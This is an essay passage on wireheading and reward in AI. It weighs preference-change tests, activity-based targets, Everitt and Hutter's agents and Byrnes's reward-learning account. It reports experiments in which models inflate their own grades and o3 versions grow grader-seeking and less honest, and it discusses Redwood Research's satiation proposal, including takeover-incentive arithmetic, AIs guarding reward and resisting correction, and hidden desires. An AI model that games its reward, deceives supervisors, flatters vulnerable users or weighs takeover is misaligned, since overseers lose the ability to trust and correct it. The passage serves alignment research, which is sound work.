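This test works well for heroin. Addiction weakens a person's ability to stop, so the change is illegitimate however highly the addict rates the drug afterwards. The test also allows education, because students can choose a course before they can appreciate everything it will teach.

Insisting on legitimacy excludes some changes that people might reasonably want. A commenter on the series compared them to a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. For example, someone might sensibly agree to a treatment that they can't interrupt. The person who replied conceded that insisting on legitimacy means missing out on some good changes. It would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but the alternative is to let an AI change people's values whenever it expects a good result.

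Children are a more serious problem for the test, since they don't choose their upbringing and can't easily stop it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) list other cases in which institutions deliberately shape what people want, including civic education and campaigns against smoking. They don't try to rule out such influence, but they want limits that prevent manipulation and for people to be able to endorse an AI's effect on their preferences when they reflect on it.

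An AI can still choose the education that scored only 1 if it goes by what people want on reflection. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain sort of person, and abstract values. A student who finds mathematics lessons dull may still be determined to become an engineer. Suppose the lessons score 6 when judged by that ambition. An AI that goes by the student's commitments will then prefer the lessons to music, without counting any taste it creates. An addict who craves heroin may similarly be committed to giving it up, and the AI would then help them to stop instead of supplying the drug.

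This improves on counting cravings, but it helps only people who already have a suitable commitment. For example, a boy who has never heard of engineering can't want to be an engineer. Developers also have to decide which layer should take priority when the layers conflict, because people sometimes have commitments they would be better off without, like the unhappy poet's.

The wording of a question can also influence what people say they want on reflection. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when researchers gave them survival rates instead of death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Without saying anything false, an AI that needs someone's consent could choose wording that gets a yes from a person who would have said no to a different wording.

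### Counting activity done for its own sake

Developers could also score what people do instead of how they feel. An AI would then get credit when people climb mountains, write songs or spend time with friends because they care about doing so. Someone on a heroin drip does almost nothing, so the AI would gain very little by putting them there.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers what people would do if technology had solved all their problems. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom treats safe wireheading as the worst case and asks readers not to dismiss it too quickly. A person could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling both a parent's joy at a child's birth and a scientist's excitement at a discovery. If bliss seemed meaningless, engineers could add a feeling of meaning. The remaining worry is that this is cheating, and Bostrom responds with a series of suggestions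 for people with increasingly strict standards.

People who object only to wireheading could spend their time appreciating art, perhaps with improved minds that get more out of it. Quiet pleasures such as drinking tea could also last. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier, which contradicts Bramble's claim that purely repeated pleasures add nothing. People who want effort and possible failure could play sports or climb Everest. They could ask a machine to carry them to the summit, just as climbers today could hire a helicopter, but climbers know that this wouldn't count.

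People who want to make a difference are harder to satisfy. One person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to help. The *Book Review* calls this a little gimmicky. For people with still stricter standards, the best answer it finds in the book is ritual, religious or otherwise. For example, if a grandmother wants her descendants to remember her, a machine can't do it for them.

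The review also argues that sport probably would not survive. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would show only who had missed training. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the helpful machines are absent and a climber who falls really dies. Someone would then have to decide whether to rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and no longer accepts the risk.

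These examples show how much the standard matters for an AI that promotes activity. If the target is "time spent helping others", the AI could arrange millions of sad pledges and assign a climber to each. If it is "time absorbed in an activity for its own sake", the AI could develop a drug that makes people passionate about noughts and crosses. The players wouldn't be idle or craving their next dose, and their games would need fewer resources than mountains do. The result would differ from the heroin drip, but not enough to reassure many people.

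An AI can also spoil an activity by doing it too well. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a "practice" to identify activities that people may want to protect from automation. The post calls systems that take over the human part "substitutive AI". An AI told to promote human mathematics would have to leave some theorems for humans to prove, even if it could prove them all itself.

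Peli Grietzer, who wrote the essay on practices in The Gradient, sums up its restriction on methods as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". An AI that values kindness would spread kindness only by being kind. An earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, gives a rough formula in which the AI adds a score for how kind its present action is to a score for how much kindness it expects to show in future. Both scores have a ceiling, and the ceiling on future kindness is lower.

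Suppose the ceilings are 10 for present kindness and 3 for future kindness, again with invented numbers. A very kind act might score 8 for the present and 1 for the future, a total of 9. A slightly less kind act that teaches the AI to be kinder later might score 7 and 3, a total of 10, so the AI would choose it. A cruel plan that would lead to an enormous amount of kindness would score 0 and 3, so the AI would reject it. Without a ceiling on future kindness, the AI would choose the cruel plan.

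This is a useful way to stop an AI from sacrificing everything to maximize a distant total. The Gradient's essay adds that an agent engaged in philosophy as a practice has no reason to ask whether it should fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, and only compares ways its own tradition might continue. An AI like this would also have no reason to produce hedonium, unless its practice was producing pleasure.

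That condition matters because the formula works for almost any *x*. "Promote pleasure pleasantly" would rule out dragging people to the drip by force, but an AI could still introduce them to it gently, with pleasant company and no withdrawal. The formula does change what an AI chooses once it has ratings for kindness, so a commenter under the earlier post was too harsh in calling the definition meaningless or tautological and expecting it to lead to circular arguments. But the ratings have to come from outside the formula, and they determine whether putting someone on a drip counts as kind.

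It is also hard to say where an activity ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her finish a proof, and whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks these questions are difficult but not meaningless. He also imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that harvests the Earth to serve one couple better. He answers that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern every activity and the work that supports it. The essay sketches how developers might train an AI to have such values but reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether the training would work.

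In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues propose a broader target that includes activity as well as health, satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Users would decide what counts as flourishing, so they call the AI's help "consented guidance" rather than enforcement of someone else's idea of the good life. They also cite neuroscience that describes flourishing as certain patterns of brain activity involved in making meaning, not simply as pleasure. Developers should be careful about targeting those patterns, because an AI could stimulate them directly, just as Bostrom's engineers could supply a feeling of meaning.

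### Five test cases

Forced heroin is an easy case because each of these approaches gives an AI a reason not to inject someone who is sober and unwilling. Cases from ordinary medicine and everyday life are harder. The last case in the table is a safe treatment that makes everything in a person's life somewhat more pleasant.

| Case | Ignore changed tastes | Both selves approve | Legitimate change | Activity |
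|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced heroin | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Antidepressants | Ignores much of the benefit | Accepts if the patient wants them | Accepts if the patient can choose and stop | Accepts if the patient does more |
| Pain relief for the dying | Accepts | Accepts if the patient wants it | Accepts if the patient agrees | Gives little reason for it |
| Falling in love | Ignores much of the benefit | Depends on the earlier self | Unclear | Accepts |
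| Freely chosen rise in mood | Depends on what is delicate | Accepts | Accepts | Gives little reason for it |

When an antidepressant works, food, music and company may become enjoyable again. If the capacity to enjoy things counts as delicate, an AI that ignores changes to it will account for the drug's side effects but miss most of the benefit. The patient's present wish to get better could make up for this, but some people are too depressed to want treatment or to believe it will help. If they refuse treatment they would later be grateful for, a rule that requires their approval both before and after leaves them ill. Under the legitimacy test, someone has to judge whether the refusal is the patient's own choice or a symptom, and doctors, who already face this question, don't always agree on the answer.

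Pain relief for a dying woman shows that activity can't be the whole target. An AI with that target has a reason to give her morphine if it lets her talk to her family, but not if it only lets her rest. It might even reduce the dose to keep her awake to play chess, which would be cruel. The path-specific rule works well here, because she wants the relief by her present tastes. Any dependence on morphine is a side effect, and she may not live long enough for it to matter.

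People who fall in love come to care enormously about someone who was once a stranger, so most of the benefit depends on a change in what they value. An AI that gets no credit for such changes might introduce two people because they would enjoy dinner together, but not because they might marry. Some people firmly decide to stay single, fall in love anyway, and are later very glad they did. Nobody directs this process the way Daniel directed his when he learned to love jazz, although a person can usually break off contact. Perhaps the change is legitimate as long as nobody manipulates the couple. In that case, the romance would be illegitimate if an AI secretly arranged every meeting, even if the same meetings could have happened by chance.

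A freely chosen rise in mood is the closest of these cases to the drip. The path-specific rule gives no definite answer, because developers could reasonably put mood on the delicate list or leave it off. The AI may provide the treatment if mood is off the list, but if mood is on it, the AI gets no credit for the improvement, even though the person asked for it.

### Allowed routes to the drip

Somebody therefore has to decide which causes are allowed, because the method doesn't specify them. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. If developers make it alone, they impose their view on everyone else. If the AI learns the definition from the public, it may have a reason to influence what the public says. The developers could fix the definition before they switch the AI on, but then they might be stuck with their mistakes, just as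 Bob was stuck with his conspiracy theories.

A powerful AI might also bring people to the drip without breaking the rules. Suppose people's moods run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the ideal drip, and a treatment raises someone's mood by 1 point while slightly reducing their interest in everything else. The AI offers it once a month and honestly explains the effects each time. The person is always free to refuse, but they choose to accept and are glad afterwards that they did. Starting from 0, they reach 100 in a little over eight years, although the idea would have horrified them at the start.

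Developers could require the original self to approve of the final result. This would block the hundredth treatment, but it would also block many educations. A boy who likes only football may become a man who likes only medieval history, through a series of steps that each seemed like a good idea, and the boy might have been horrified by the result too. To treat the two cases differently, the developers need a reason to think that liking medieval history is a better outcome than being on the drip, so they have to judge the outcome as well as the process.

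Honest persuasion raises a similar difficulty. A friend who recommends jazz says whatever comes to mind, but an AI that talks to millions of people can learn which true remark, at which moment, makes someone most likely to accept the next treatment. Each remark might be acceptable from a friend. The legitimacy test draws on our experience of ordinary human influence, so it may be too weak for remarks selected this way. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, people's values may be fairly stable under everyday influence and still be easy to manipulate.

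The AI could also leave existing people alone and create new ones who enjoy the drip from their first moment. It would not have changed their tastes, and they would have had no earlier self who could refuse. Asking how their tastes would have developed without the AI makes no sense, because without the AI they wouldn't exist. A rule about how people change therefore needs a second rule about which people the AI may create.

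Combining the restrictions would close some of these routes. If an AI gets no credit for changing people's tastes or moods, it has no reason to search for the honest remark that leads to the next treatment. A legitimacy rule could deal with the changes it causes by accident, and people who wanted an education or a better mood could still ask for one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about imperfect arrangements like this, since humans generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to please. The drawback is that such an AI would often leave people as they are. It would wait for the depressed patient to ask for treatment, and it would never tell the boy who likes football about medieval history hoping he would come to love it.

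## What people and AI systems trained by reward do

Most people know that heroin is pleasant, and most of them avoid it. Human brains learn from reward, so if learning from reward always produced a mind that wanted reward above everything else, people who understood heroin would go to great lengths to get it. Most don't, so an AI trained by reward might not try to seize its own reward signal. Similarly, an AI rewarded whenever people feel happy may not end up aiming at happiness. It might come to care about telling the jokes and doing the chores that made people happy, and have no interest in putting anyone on a heroin drip.

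Heroin's after-effects would put off even someone who wanted nothing but pleasure, so a better example is a pill that would make a father blissful for life but end his love for his children. Many fathers would probably refuse the pill, even if they were certain they would never regret taking it.

### How reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a cleaning robot drops litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing just beforehand, which might be spotting the litter, steering towards it and closing the gripper. The presses don't strengthen a plan to get the button pressed, because the robot has never had one. When the robot later learns how the button works, it judges pressing it by its existing desires, which are about litter. Pressing the button would leave the litter on the floor and make the robot care about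 buttons, so the robot has a reason not to press it.

Selecting for a result doesn't always produce a desire for that result. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet plenty of people use contraception. Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, and people often cite this as a reason to expect those systems to want reward. But in the robot's training, binned litter and button presses always came together, so training equally favoured a robot that wanted clean floors and one that wanted presses.

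This argument is most convincing for a system that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already learned about rewards, graders and exam technique from text before its reinforcement learning begins. It may already have thoughts about pleasing a grader, and reward can strengthen those too.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learns like a human brain might behave, gives a more detailed account in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He considers systems that learn to predict both the world and their own rewards, then use those predictions to plan. He pictures such a system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent's desire for something is 10 points but getting it brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever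 the agent was thinking about when the surprise came. The whole system is built to maximise reward, but the agent that makes its plans wants things like food and friendship.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing but reward). He thinks almost all humans have at most the weak kind, though he doubts that feeling good is quite the same as getting the brain's reward signal. The order in which people learn things may help explain this. A child finds out early that sweets are rewarding, and once she expects the reward, the learning process has no error to correct. If she reads years later that sweets set off certain signals in her brain, she doesn't start wanting the signals, because she already expects the reward from sweets. Timing may matter too, since the learning process may give most of the credit to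 whatever came just before the reward, such as unwrapping the sweet.

These considerations affect how strong the drive is likely to be, but they don't guarantee that it stays weak. Byrnes still thinks controlling a robot with a physical reward button would be a bad idea, because the robot might want to grab the button. He suggests that developers could try to find the concept of reward inside an AI and hold its appeal at neutral.

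People can also learn to fear heroin without trying it, because they hear what happens to users. An AI might learn a similar fear of easy reward if its training included long tasks in which cheating at one stage spoils the next. For example, an AI that fakes test results can't later build working software on them. The AI would have to learn this fear before it became good at finding ways to cheat.

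A system trained by reward may start cheating out of habit, without planning to. If a language model is rewarded whenever a second model answers "yes", it may at first use the word "yes" slightly too often and eventually fill the page with it. Developers who catch the habit early can stop it from growing, but a system that plans well could still find the same trick later. A learned fear also protects least against the ideal drip, because that drip would provide no bad examples to learn from.

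### Why further learning may lead back to the drug

A robot that never presses its reward button never learns how rewarding the button is. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an AI that keeps learning will tend to develop desires that fit its reward more and more closely, including the mistakes in it. If the reward depended on people's signs of happiness, as in Hibbard's 2001 plan, an AI that began by caring about jokes could end up wanting something like the heroin drip, even though nobody chose pleasure as its target.

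Whether an agent comes to prefer a drug can depend on whether it takes a first dose. In an example with invented numbers, an agent rates an untried drug at −5 because of what it has heard, and its favourite pastime at 4. The drug brings a reward of 10, and each dose closes half the gap between the rating and the reward. After one dose the rating is 2.5, so the agent still prefers its pastime. After two it is 6.25, and from then on the agent prefers the drug. If it never takes the first dose, the rating stays at −5.

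Many learning algorithms occasionally try untested actions. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of trying the drug each day has a 63 per cent chance of trying it at least once in 100 days. Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning agent that explores very thoroughly will eventually find the most rewarding behaviour, but exploring that thoroughly would be too risky for a person or an expensive robot.

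People can also stay away from a temptation on purpose. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". A capable AI could do the same, or edit its own code to stop its desires from changing. Byrnes compares such an AI to a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He considers this resistance to changing desires a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

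An AI that protects its desires is good news only if those desires are good, because it will also resist correction if they are bad. The developers could switch off the process that updates the desires, but the AI would then have to apply old desires to situations nobody had prepared it for. Byrnes sees problems with both leaving the process on and switching it off, and says he has no elegant solution.

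The human case may also be a limited guide to AI. A very simple agent might be satisfied by a video of someone pressing its reward button. A cleverer one would want the real button pressed, and a still cleverer one might notice the wire that carries the reward signal. A sceptic can argue that evolution gave humans an attachment to the real world, which reward learning within one lifetime would not have produced, and that nobody has done the same for AI. Someone who agrees with Byrnes can reply that an agent that keeps learning would find the video unrewarding and lose interest, but would have to tamper with the wire at least once before it could get hooked on doing so. Both sides can agree that direct reward is hard to give up after trying it, but they disagree about how likely a clever agent is to try it.

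### Agents that value the world instead of their reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the difference between these two kinds of agent a mathematical form. Their example is a chess-playing AI that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The *reinforcement-learning agent*, as they define it, chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The *utility agent* chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is a score for the state of the world itself, in this case the position on the board:

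- Reinforcement-learning agent: value of an action = Σ P(state | action) × P(reward | state) × reward
- Utility agent: value of an action = Σ P(state | action) × utility(state)

Suppose either agent would win an honest game with probability 0.6 and otherwise lose. Honest play is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both. Each could instead rig its sensor to report a win, but would lose the game. Rigging is worth 1 to the reinforcement-learning agent and −1 to the utility agent, because the utility agent's formula doesn't include the reward.

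Everitt and Hutter compare this to the debate over Nozick's experience machine. They write that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not. The comparison works well for what an AI does to itself, but a utility agent's refusal to enter doesn't protect anyone else. A utility function can score anything in the world, including the pleasure in other people's brains, so a utility agent with an experience-based target would put everyone else in the machine while staying out itself.

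A utility function for "make humans happy" is also very hard to write down. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that doesn't know the true utility function and treats its rewards as evidence about it. The agent could still rig this evidence, and they prove that without a further restriction, it values every action exactly as the reinforcement-learning agent does.

Everitt and Hutter add a restriction that lets the agent take an action only if its prediction of the reward it will see agrees with its prediction of the reward the resulting state would deserve. Suppose there are three possible rewards, and the agent has no idea which positions on the board win. It gives any position a one in three chance of deserving the top reward. If it rigged its sensor, it would be certain of seeing the top reward, so the predictions disagree and the rule forbids rigging it. Everitt and Hutter prove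 that among the allowed actions, the agent cares only about the state of the world, judged by its current beliefs about what is valuable.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that rewards arrive undistorted unless the agent deliberately interferes. How to give a real system the right starting beliefs remains an open question. Training by reward also may not produce either kind of agent as defined. The cleaning robot learned entirely from reward, yet it behaved more like the utility agent.

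### Evidence from language models

Africa and Ting tested what language models do when they can set their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one version, the reward was the true score for the task. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the grade the model gave itself was the reward.

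When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. The gap between self-grades and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is much clearer. Models whose grades didn't affect their reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so the link to reward added about 0.37. Some of the remaining gap may come from the measure of accuracy, which scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words could get a low score.

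Africa and Ting also prove that if faking the measurement always earns the maximum reward and honest work always earns less, an agent that maximises reward will always fake it. Their results fit this prediction, but they fit the account of the cleaning robot equally well. High grades led to high rewards, so training made high grades more common, whether or not the models had any concept of reward. Accuracy earned nothing in that version, so the models lost no reward by neglecting the task, yet Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The experiment is a good reason not to let models set their own rewards, but it provides little evidence about what they want.

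A newer experiment addresses that question more directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models change their behaviour when their beliefs about a grader change. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a particular style of Python code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The two preferences had to conflict because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style in the belief that the user would like it too.

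The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use the style. In a hypothetical case, if one copy uses it 80 per cent of the time when the grader likes it, and the other uses it 30 per cent of the time when only the other authority does, the gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers calculated this gap at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the models' preferences among the other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero.

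The models' honesty also came to depend on what they believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. Its belief about the grader affected a late version's honesty much more than an early version's. In another case, a late version was supposed to give a random odd number, but it noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

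Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. One such model, based on gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less for a model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the exploiting behaviour more weakly.

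These results count against the claim that systems trained by reward never care about reward, and the growth during training is what we would expect from Byrnes's argument about continued learning. But a model could try to please a grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, and the method can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Doing what a grader likes is also much milder than taking control of the grader. The o3 versions had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

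### How far user approval resembles pleasure

Developers can also reward a chatbot when its users approve of what it says. An AI can increase users' approval, like their pleasure, either by doing something useful or by manipulating them, and flattery can increase both approval and pleasure.

Suppose a hundred users tell a chatbot that they plan to stop taking a medicine they need, and that praise for the plan would annoy 95 of them and delight the other five. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer gets more approval by arguing against the plan. One that can tell the users apart will praise the plan to the five and reason with the others, and all hundred will approve. Its average rating will be high, and developers who test it by posing as typical users may find nothing wrong, even though it is harming the five users who welcome its praise.

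Approval differs from pleasure because it can be a judgement about something else. A patient may approve of a painful operation, and a programmer approves of code that works. If developers ask for a rating only after the user has seen the consequences, flattery should get lower ratings. This helps less if the AI can change how people will judge it later, as Bob's AI did when it turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

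An AI that wanted only approval would have little reason to put people on a heroin drip, because people in a stupor don't rate anything. It would prefer users alert enough to keep pressing the approval button, perhaps as compulsively as Portenoy's patient turned her dial. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that training on human reactions can reward shallow ways of producing them, but weaker evidence that an AI would go on to maximise how good people feel.

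### Giving an AI the reward it wants

If an AI develops a desire for high scores, developers could give it high scores. Redwood Research's 2026 proposal *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying an AI's unintended desires when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. It compares these desires to hunger. Most hungry people would steal food if they had no other way to eat, but wanting food doesn't make anyone a bad person, and a well-fed person can think about other things.

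Suppose an AI wants a reward of 1 after each task. The developers promise to give it almost that much however well it does, plus a small bonus for good work, but nothing if they catch it undermining their control. If the AI wants the reward to change a model's weights, the developers can update a copy that they never use. Calculating these updates for every answer would add about 70 per cent to the cost of running the AI, but an AI that only wants a good grade would cost less to satisfy.

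The arrangement is meant to make attempting a takeover not worth the risk for the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover would give the AI a reward of 1, a failed one would give it 0, and cooperation normally brings 0.5. The AI then gains by attempting a takeover if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Now suppose the developers promise 0.99 for cooperation, and the AI is 95 per cent sure they will keep their promise and expects 0 if they don't. Cooperation is then worth about 0.94, so the AI gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 94 per cent.

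This safety measure gives the AI a harmless drip. Unlike a person on a heroin drip, the AI is supposed to keep working, and satisfying one desire is meant to give others, such as wanting to be helpful, more influence. Using the measure doesn't require believing that a high score is good for the AI or that the AI feels anything when it gets one.

The proposal works best if the desire is limited in time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, or task, and argues that related motives are at least comparably plausible. Some of these would be much harder to satisfy. An AI that wants to influence which models the developers use for important work can't get what it wants from an unused copy. One that wants as much reward as possible for as long as possible has a reason to guard its supply against everyone, including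 the developers who provide it.

Satisfying an AI's easily met desire can make it more dangerous if it also has other, bad desires. Suppose nine tenths of its motivation is a desire for reward and one tenth is a desire for power. Once it has all the reward it wants, the desire for power may drive most of its behavior. Redwood Research thinks satisfying the desire for reward is probably a bad idea in that case, although the AI would still have a strong reason to avoid getting caught. Redwood also accepts that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take control anyway.

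People who commented on drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still work hard. Some couldn't see why it would do worse, and others thought its performance would almost certainly drop enough to make the plan fail. An AI that keeps trying after its tenth failed test because it wants the reward may give up sooner once the reward is guaranteed. More training might restore the effort, but it might also leave the AI unsatisfied with the same reward, much as tolerance leaves a heroin user unsatisfied with the same dose.

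Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants, and it may have reasons not to tell them. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charity donation and a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most, it denied having such hidden desires. It chose the donation in one of two conversations and declined to choose in the other. It may have been telling the truth, or it may have expected developers to disapprove of any other answer.

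A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, raises the further difficulty that AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards may do so mostly by reflex, in which case there is no desire to satisfy. It suggests giving an AI a harmless desire to score well on the current task, so that training strengthens this desire instead of something worse. Once the AI is in use, its developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The AI would have to believe them and still have some good motives to guide its work.

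The same essay lists serious drawbacks. Teaching an AI to care about scores might make it exploit flaws earlier and more often, and a unified desire for a high score could make it better at scheming than a collection of reflexes would. The AI might also become less able to use the skills it learned while seeking scores once it no longer needed to seek them. Redwood announced experiments on the idea but gave no results, so it is unclear whether the desire would work as intended.

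Even if such a promise worked, it would not make an experience-based target safe. A promise can satisfy an AI that wants a perfect score on its current task, but not one that wants as much pleasant experience as possible.
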